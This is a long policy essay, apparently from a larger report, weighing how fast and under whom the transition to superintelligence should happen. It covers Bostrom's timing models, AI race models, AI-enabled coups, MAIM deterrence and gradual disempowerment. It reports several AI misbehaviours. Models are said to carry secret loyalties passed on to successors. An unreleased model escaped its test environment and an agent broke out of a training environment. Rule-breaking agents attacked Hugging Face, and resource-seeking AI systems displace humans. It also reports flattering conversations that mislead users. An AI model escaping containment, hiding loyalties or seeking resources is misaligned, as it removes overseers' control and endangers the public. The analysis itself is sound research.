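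Bostrom responded to similar complaints from other readers on LessWrong. He said that considering only people now alive may be one part of a more plausible moral view, and that philosophers often have to examine such parts separately. He also argued that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. On consent, he said that a patient decides whether to have surgery, but someone can still work out the odds to inform her decision.

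That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a failed launch, unlike a failed operation, would also kill everyone who had refused the risk. It is also unclear what most people want. Stefan Schubert and colleagues found in 2019 that most people didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad when simply asked, but most did after imagining that humanity would otherwise have a very good future.

The reader who reran the basic model also pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could instead mean the expected fraction of people who die. In the now-or-never model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies would then be equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would approve of that plan, yet anyone who cares about future generations should prefer it to Bostrom's gamble, because the survivors could have children.

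Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that his later models include more considerations. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology progress, and that the plan would produce very unequal lives. The distinction between killing and letting something happen is weaker for a developer who knowingly launches a system that will probably kill everyone. The later models can also justify taking large risks. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, people following the basic waiting rule would launch while it is still 32 per cent.

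Medical progress without superintelligence would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die during it. If such progress halved the death rate, the 9.5-year wait in the basic model would become almost 16 years. In Bostrom's five-year scenario, with a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system is ready. He also accepts that waiting 50 years might make sense if people became confident of a 90 per cent drop in age-related decline within five years.

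A critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely progress in longevity research is, even though it could change his conclusion. Bostrom replied that this research has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Narrow medical systems could therefore save lives both by treating people now and by giving everyone more time to make superintelligence safe.

### A launch without a transition

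Bostrom's models assume a single moment of launch, after which everyone either dies or becomes healthy. He acknowledges that deployment may be gradual, but expects the same tradeoffs to apply. On a gradual path, however, people could get some of the medical benefits before anyone built the most dangerous systems, so they would not have to choose one date for both.

The models also leave out most of the transition cost, including lost work, and in them death is the worst outcome, although permanent dictatorship might be worse. Bostrom models a more dangerous world by doubling the death rate once the system is ready. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 80 per cent, this shortens the best pause from 2.2 to 1.3 years. Doubling the rate makes sense for dangers that superintelligence would end, such as terrorists using weaker AI, but not for dangers that come from hurrying, such as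 a rival state attacking because it fears losing a race.

The omitted harms matter more to the decision if people discount the distant future. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and safety research has stalled. Without discounting, the average person loses 27 expected years of life from a year's delay. A man laid off during a recession loses the equivalent of 2.8 years' earnings, so sparing workers that much smaller loss could hardly justify the delay. With 3 per cent discounting, the loss from the same delay is equivalent to only about five months of life. Waiting a year would then be worthwhile if governments could use the time to spare people at least that much harm on average.

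## Is the transition safer with one developer, a few or many?

Bostrom's calculations treat humanity as a single decision-maker that can finish a superintelligent system and then hold it back for 16 months. A developer with no serious rivals might manage that. To wait that long, a developer whose closest competitor was three months behind would have to give up its lead or persuade the competitor to wait too. But a developer without rivals would have nobody to stop it if its leaders, or the government behind them, used the AI to seize power.

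### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

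Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and μ (mu) equally likely. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

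Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

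s = μ/(e × n)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. A team with four rivals seldom wins, so it seldom pays for having made its own AI more dangerous.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e × (n − 1)), capped at 1. Weaker teams therefore take bigger risks.

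If every team knows every other team's capability, only the top two matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, e is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To draw level, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30 per cent chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth half as much to it, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would overtake it. The highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is therefore its lead divided by e. If e were 1, that level would be only 0.3.

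The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. It is usually higher when they know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, because even a very capable leader has to hurry if the runner-up is close. The reverse can be true when skill counts for little and the teams don't mind losing much. If μ is 1 and e is 0.5, two teams run a 56 per cent risk when they know only their own capabilities and a 42 per cent risk when they know each other's, because a leader that can see it is well ahead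 has less reason to hurry.

More teams can also occasionally reduce the risk. If μ is 4, e is 0.5 and teams know only their own capabilities, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

People seem to behave somewhat like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's last move. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. The game carried no risk of a real disaster, though, so AI developers might behave differently.

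The model assumes that safety always costs speed and that every team knows how much risk it is taking. It therefore treats a team with no rivals as perfectly safe, though a real monopoly could misjudge its own system and cause a disaster. The model also leaves out war and misuse, so a dictator who used a perfectly reliable AI to take over a country would count as a success.

### Seizing power without helpers

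Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed thousands of people to go along with it. When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the special forces they had chosen to storm the Russian parliament refused to do it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for such cooperation by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. They worry about leaders of AI companies as well as heads of state and military officers.

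"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three risk factors for a small group using AI to seize power. The first is AI that is openly loyal to a single person. A president who replaced army officers with AI systems that obeyed only him would no longer have to worry about officers refusing an illegal order. The second is secret loyalty. An AI system could appear to serve an army or a ministry while working for whoever had tampered with its training, and if AI systems design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. The third is exclusive access. If a company's executives had AI far better than anyone else's, they could set thousands of copies to work on cyberattacks, weapons and political strategy before outsiders knew it existed.

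Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and governments to require that military AI follow the law. They recommend that independent experts search models, training data and code for secret loyalties. Strong internal security would make it harder for an insider to tamper with a model or run a copy without safeguards. They also want developers to tell outsiders how they are using their computing power and what their models can do. Developers should give several independent groups access to the strongest capabilities, because a legislature with AI as good as the president's, for example, would be harder to outmanoeuvre.

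These safeguards are worth having however many developers there are. But rules are least effective against the people who enforce them, and auditors can't yet be sure of finding a well-hidden loyalty. Wider access can help even when nobody detects a plot, but it can increase misuse if it extends to people who want to hack hospitals. Giving access to courts, legislators and auditors carries much less of that risk than publishing a model's weights.

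Exclusive access is already a practical concern. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would keep the models away from criminals unless someone stole them, but it would also give a few people abilities that nobody outside could match or properly examine.

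Having several companies makes wrongdoing more likely to be exposed, because a rival with comparable models has the expertise and the motive to expose it. This helps less if they all supply the same government, since each could sell a president obedient AI soldiers.

### One Western project or several

Some people want the United States to merge its AGI efforts into one national project, like the Manhattan Project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that this would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

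A merger would end the race between American companies, but that race has some good effects. Companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Government regulation could curb the worst of the racing without a merger, although as of early December 2026 Congress had passed no law to regulate frontier AI.

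The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips, it might get further ahead and have more time to pause later. China might respond by pooling its own chips or by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also struggle to explain a pause. Forethought also expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and less innovative, which could be an advantage for anyone who wants capabilities to advance more slowly.

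A single project would give thieves fewer places to attack, and it could use the government's best security. But it would be a much more valuable target, so foreign spies might try harder and start sooner. Theft by criminals would probably become less likely, but theft by China might not.

A single project looks clearly worse than competing projects on the risk of someone seizing power. No other Western company could match its models or spot a secret loyalty in them, and it would work closely with a government led by one president. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and Congress could limit what the project was allowed to do, but a government can reverse such rules and a project that was already very powerful might ignore them. Competition between developers constrains them even without enforcement, because they have to sell good products to survive.

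### Sharing ownership between countries

A coalition of countries might be harder for one leader to capture. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its proposal on Intelsat, which a group of mostly Western countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the largest training runs outside the project. Other countries that agreed not to train such models would get a share of the equity and cheap access to AI, and countries that refused would lose AI-related trade.

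The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could make most decisions alone. To release a model's weights or change its basic goals, it would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The other founders would together own 15 per cent of the shares. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all the other founders would have 67 per cent between them, barely more than two thirds.

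Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. These checks would be weaker once the model was unlocked and running, because a government that controlled a data centre might then be able to copy the model or disable the switches.

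The project would speed up at first, paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get far enough ahead to slow down at the most dangerous stage. That gamble resembles the one OpenAI made when it favoured an early start, and has the same weakness. China could join but would not be a founder, and if it stayed out, the project's larger training runs might make China hurry.

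Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would instead leave development to one or more companies and encourage people and governments worldwide to buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies and could block an unsafe product, but it would promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. Investors in rival countries would then gain from an American success, which might make those countries less desperate to win the race or sabotage the American effort. Bostrom describes the model as close to the status quo and says he doesn't have great conviction in it.

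Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than nationalisation by the United States, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. It is about 0.96 if Americans share AGI equally and nobody else has any, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for the ownership of shares worldwide. Both are extremely unequal, and owning shares isn't the same as having influence. In Bostrom's illustration, a founder who held 1 per cent of a company in shares with 1,000 votes each would have about 91 per cent of the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares. He says that voting rights should ideally be widespread too, but founders have little reason to agree.

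On LessWrong, one reader of *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* objected that the proposal would make the enormous gains of founders and early investors seem legitimate, even though these people had made extinction more likely. Someone replied that governments could still tax very large gains heavily. Another comment defending the proposal called it a "dual veto", because both the company and the government would have to favour a project before it could proceed, whereas under nationalisation the government alone would decide.

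That is an advantage over a state monopoly, provided the company and the government stay independent of each other. But Bostrom expects regulation to be too slow if AI improves rapidly, and says the two may have to work unusually closely together. The more closely they cooperate, the less likely either is to stop the other. He also accepts that foreign shareholding isn't enough today to make rivals abandon their own projects. A Chinese fund that owned a tenth of an American AI company would have no guarantee that the US government would let China use the company's best model.

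### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models weaken exclusive access the most. If opposition parties, newspapers and small countries can run AI almost as good as the government's, a coup is harder to plan in secret and easier to resist. But criminals can run it too, and the developer can't withdraw it once it's released. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate July's attack, so strict control of AI can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

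With many developers, somebody is more likely to make a reckless decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe to release, and their mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one bad release is then 10 per cent with one developer, 41 per cent with five and 88 per cent with twenty. Real mistakes are less independent, since developers read the same research, but cautious developers still can't undo a careless one's release. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

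Few of those programmes could build a frontier model, because the chips and electricity cost too much. Open weights therefore spread the use of AI much more widely than its development. Thousands of firms can adapt a model from Moonshot or DeepSeek, but most could not train a successor if those two companies stopped publishing weights.

The gap between open and closed models also limits how long the leading companies can set the pace. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, based on public models. If the leading companies stopped improving their models for half a year and open-weight developers carried on at the same speed, the open models would roughly catch up. The leaders' unreleased models may give them longer, and the followers might also slow down to the extent that they learn from the leaders' work. But a group of American companies probably can't hold back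 the rest of the world for years unless governments or Chinese developers join in.

Customers of American AI developers can already switch to Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs consider the use of these models a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work. A ban would make it easier for American developers to slow down without losing those customers, but it would also leave the customers more dependent on a few companies at home.

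Goertzel proposes building AGI that nobody owns. On SingularityNET, developers offer AI programs to one another and to customers, and track payments on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. He wants AGI to run on many people's computers in many countries, with open code, so that no company or head of state can control it. If this worked, it would address his fear of a struggle over the first AGI.

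Open code doesn't spread computing power, though. If a few companies own most of the suitable data centres, they can run the most copies of a decentralised AGI, or take the code and improve it privately. If the network has no owner, nobody can switch it off after an accident. In the short run, Goertzel's project also adds another competitor to the race.

### Attacking to stop a rival

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other military powers and prevent anyone else from catching up. This is speculative, but a government that thought it plausible might attack a rival before the rival could finish.

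In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope to turn that temptation into deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would threaten to disable any rival project that might give its owner lasting dominance. A power would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The powers would discuss in advance which activities would provoke which response, develop ways to inspect one another's work, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American monopoly project partly because they think China would be unlikely to wait for it to succeed.

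MAIM relies on preventing a rival from ever getting superintelligence, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. A state therefore has to know when its rival is close. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that it might not. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials by releasing a strong model that had needed much less computing power than American ones. A state could lose everything by missing a rival's breakthrough, so it has a reason to act on weak evidence.

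Suppose a state's rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a dash for superintelligence in a given year. The state's spies detect 90 per cent of real dashes, but they also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would then be real, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that wasn't making a dash.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed warnings would reduce the danger. They most want to deter AI research that no longer needs people, which may be hard to detect from outside. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a foreign intelligence agency would struggle to tell when the last researchers had stopped making the decisions. Hendrycks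 and Khoja accept some ambiguity, and point out that no country has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response.

A different objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is that a state that abandons its project under threat loses about as much as it would if the threat were carried out, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push the state towards less dangerous methods, and that protecting its data centres would use up resources and slow it down. This is plausible for early sabotage, but less reassuring if the state responds by making its project so secure that only missiles could stop it, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to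 be strong enough to keep models away from criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. A frontier developer that protected its models properly would therefore weaken the deterrent.

A single national project is easier to monitor than ten companies, but it is also more alarming because its purpose is obvious. Sabotage can't remove an open-weight model that people have already copied, although it could still delay the next one. If rivals had models nearly as good as the leader's, they would have less reason to fear the leader, at least until AI began to improve so fast that a lead of a few months became decisive.

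Other researchers at RAND would rather make coming second less disastrous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, however fast AI advances. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough can wait for better evidence before it attacks. Resilience may not be enough against a superintelligence that can invent new weapons faster than anyone can defend against them, but it has a much better chance against a lead of several months in today's kind of AI. It also doesn't require either side to guess correctly what the other is building.

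## Can a gradual transition still leave most people powerless?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies through small improvements in AI, without a coup, a war or a sudden jump in what AI can do. Firms, governments and individuals would hand over one task after another as AI became better or cheaper than a person at each, and nobody would need to plan the result. A slow transition might spare workers a wait for retraining but still leave them with no say in how the economy or the state runs. An easier transition would do little to make up for that loss if it were permanent.

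### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues describe two things that keep institutions working for people. The first is deliberate action, such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions have always needed people to function. A government that let its population starve would soon run out of taxpayers and soldiers. This second protection is easy to miss because every society has had it.

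In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Companies make coffee and shoes because people have wages to spend on them. If AI did the work, most of that money would go elsewhere, and companies would produce for whoever received it. Suppose household spending doubles while the economy grows tenfold, mostly because companies are buying chips and power plants from one another. Families can buy twice as much as before, but their spending has fallen from 70 per cent of output to 14. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich.

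Employers would have reason to switch to AI early, because they would pay lower taxes on machines and avoid the minimum wages and safety rules that protect human staff. Expectations could also speed up the switch. If students think AI will soon translate legal documents well, fewer will train as legal translators, and courts will then need the AI.

Beliefs and customs have also depended on people to spread them, which limited how much harm they could do. A sect that forbade eating, for example, would die out with its members. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could keep an idea spreading even if it harmed the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder version of this future to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever but who have little influence over the countries they live in. This is the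 most speculative part of the argument. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, some of which could easily imitate it, but Sydney did little harm.

States have needed people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials, and that need helped citizens win schools and political rights. It also meant that police and soldiers could refuse orders. AI could supply the revenue and do the enforcement instead. Elections might continue, but if ministers asked AI which laws to pass and how to write them, neither they nor the voters might understand the result.

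### How one loss leads to another

A healthy institution may correct a failing one, as when a government regulates companies, but the failing institution can also influence the healthy one. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to sway policy and public attitudes. A company that replaces its staff with AI could likewise use the savings to lobby for rules that let it replace more workers.

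A remedy that restores people's influence in one area can also weaken it in another. If a parliament taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can spend again, but they become dependent on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. Similarly, a government that gets the power to block manipulative AI content also gets power over what voters hear.

One country could refuse to take part in the transition, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies would then be those whose people had the least influence. They suggest several partial measures, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

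Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. Real people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. They may start before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. That makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely. But the alternative Jedlička expects includes major social conflict, which would make the transition more painful. Resistance also works better while people have something to withhold, and a strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

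### What oil did to governments

Some governments can already pay their bills with oil revenue instead of relying on their citizens' work. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI would put every government in that position. They say governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power, so a ruler who lives on oil gains little from building schools. AI could be worse than oil because it would also replace the oil workers and the army, and it would never run out. Even jobs where customers prefer a human may not survive. Parents might still want human teachers, but a government with no use for educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools.

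Oil money has had very different results in different countries, though. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that autocrats pay for welfare when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and drones to remove that fear. Norway has saved more than $300,000 per citizen from its oil, but it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found the oil.

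The broader research supports part of the comparison. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse*, finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive, and mixed evidence that it weakens democracies. Between 1960 and 1979, countries with oil were as likely as others to become democratic. After that, countries without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as countries with it. Ross attributes this change to governments taking over their oil industries in the 1970s, which meant the money went to rulers instead of foreign companies.

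He also describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that tested whether taxes make people hold officials to account. Villagers who experienced taxation monitored officials more closely, while those who experienced a windfall did not.

The main dispute is whether resource wealth causes authoritarianism. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism*, followed countries over long periods and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. Some of their results suggested a benefit. Ross answers that a short-term rise in oil income may change little even if decades of high income keep a dictator in office. He and Jørgen Andersen also found that Haber and Menaldo's result no longer held when the analysis allowed the effect to differ after 1980.

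Better evidence comes from countries whose oil was running out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores followed the average trend for the group. Ten years after it, 33 of the 36 were more democratic, and after 15 years their scores had risen by an average of 9 points out of 100 relative to the trend. Government revenue fell and protests grew, as we would expect if rulers had been using oil money to avoid answering to citizens. Something else could have caused the change, but it would have had to coincide with peaks that came in different years and were hard to predict.

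In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner think the harm is mostly limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and suggest that oil may have helped some new democracies last. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies despite their oil. Oil may not explain Guyana's political trouble either. In 2020, five years after ExxonMobil found huge deposits there, the government took five months to accept that it had lost an election. But a president from the rival party had suspended parliament to avoid losing a vote in 2014, the year before the discovery. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) use interviews, official records and democracy data to trace the trouble to ethnic division and winner-takes-all elections.

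A country's response may also depend on the institutions it starts with. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* treats the peak of a country's oil discoveries as an external shock. In Drago and Laine's summary, most countries became less democratic afterwards, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

The oil record is stronger evidence that AI income would entrench dictators than that it would topple established democracies. It may understate the danger, because every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and a state with advanced AI might not. But oil seems to have done its political harm once rulers controlled the money, and today's AI profits go first to private companies. Those companies also compete, and a rival's better model can make last year's nearly worthless. Much of the gain could therefore go to customers, although that wouldn't make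 governments need workers again.

### Competition without an end

Competition among AI systems could push people aside. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an essay discussed on LessWrong, optimistically assumes that AI improves smoothly, the first superhuman systems are fairly kind, and defences stop any one of them from running out of control. But it also assumes that nobody has fully solved the problem of making much stronger AI safe, and that no authority governs all the systems.

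Digital minds can copy and modify themselves. If a few care mainly about acquiring resources, they and their descendants will end up with more than the others. At first there is enough for everyone, but once the systems have claimed all the unused resources in the solar system, they can expand only by taking someone else's. The essay tentatively guesses that most biological humans would die, or have to give up being human, 10 to 80 years later. It also treats the optimistic assumptions as unrealistic.

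The speed of this process depends on how much looking after people slows an AI system's growth. Suppose AI systems with 1 per cent of all resources put everything into expansion and double their holdings each year, while the rest spend some of theirs on people and grow by 50 per cent. After 16 years the expanders have half of everything, and after 32 years they have 99 per cent. If looking after people slows the other systems so little that they grow by 99 per cent a year, the expanders need more than 900 years to reach half. But if events move hundreds or thousands of times faster than people are used to, as predicted in the essay, even a small handicap could matter within a lifetime.

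The essay accepts that the kinder systems would solve the problem if they agreed to restrain the others while they were still dominant. The economist Robin Hanson, whose ideas the essay builds on, points out that permanent restraint would take enormous power and could prevent good changes as well as bad ones.

A reader who favours muddling through gave the best reply. Someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 might have imagined it driving mills and ships, but could not have foreseen nuclear weapons or the internet. Any detailed plan made then for a permanently good future would have failed, and would probably have done more damage the more forcefully people carried it out. The reader thought that concentrating power today could produce an inescapable tyranny, but didn't promise that muddling through would work.

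The steam engine is a good argument against detailed plans, but it is weaker evidence that muddling through will work again. For the next three centuries, employers needed workers and armies needed recruits, which gave people leverage to correct mistakes. AI might take that leverage away. The essayist partly agreed with the reader, and said that people might still muddle their way to lasting safeguards.

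### Votes, shares and advisers

Retired people show that voters can do well without working. Governments in rich countries pay them pensions, partly because they vote in large numbers. But workers' taxes fund those pensions, and the officials and police who would enforce an unlawful cut have parents of their own who could lose out. If AI replaced the workers, officials and police, pensions and elections would depend much more on whether the AI obeyed the law or whoever was in office. Norway's experience suggests that it is better to settle which one AI will obey before the wealth from AI arrives.

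Owning capital would give people an income, but it may not preserve their power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich, so owners can lose influence without becoming poor. Small shareholders would have less wealth to fall back on and would need courts to protect their shares.

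AI might also help people defend their interests. Few citizens have time to read a thousand-page bill, but an AI adviser that worked for them could explain what it would cost them and who lobbied for it. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such AI delegates, though whether they would help depends on how people use them.

In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word. A few later regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

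Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favorably than average, so a company that trains its models to please people could make the problem worse. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the figures come from users who chose to send feedback, and that group may have changed. The study measured risks to individuals in single conversations, so it can't show whether citizens are losing political or economic power.

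*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare what a person could have achieved alone with what she can expect after relying on an AI adviser, judged by her original goals. The model assumes that as the adviser's influence grows, she can secure less for herself by ignoring its messages, even though her goals stay the same. An outside cap on that influence would limit this part of the loss. The model doesn't cover the adviser changing her goals, which could be harder for her to notice.

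### Would anyone notice in time?

A gradual transition gives people years to react, but they may see little reason to in the early years. Kulveit and colleagues describe a path on which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every job. Workers' pay would be rising while a strike could still achieve something.

Gradual loss of control may also involve no single event that alarms people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and caused by many systems at once. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, had a date, a victim and a company that people could question. Even in the armed forces, which have a formal chain of command, people might not detect the loss of control until they had given up authority, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The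 paper adds that researchers still need a formal framework to define such a loss.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. These measures could show that people are handing over control, but not whether they could take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and also have no realistic way to restore it.

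Suppose a tax office gives all its assessments to AI. While experienced inspectors remain, the minister can return the work to them. Twenty years later she may still have the legal right to do so, but nobody who knows how to do the job. A government could test for this loss of skill by making the office work without its AI for a week each year. The exercise would be easiest at the start, when most of the inspectors were still there, and a failure would give voters a specific reason for alarm.

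## Could anyone change the path in practice?

So far, only the companies building frontier AI have slowed it down. OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September it also paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got out of a training environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has postponed its next large training run from November until at least January 2027. Each company made these decisions on its own and can reverse them. No law or agreement between companies limits how fast AI's abilities may grow.

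### What the companies have asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 of them have signed. The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They ask only that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier". They want to make slowing down possible because they think every company and country is under too much pressure to do it alone, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Signing commits neither the employees nor their employers to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools before the government gets involved.

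Two months later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must actually slow down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, just as willing to break rules, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

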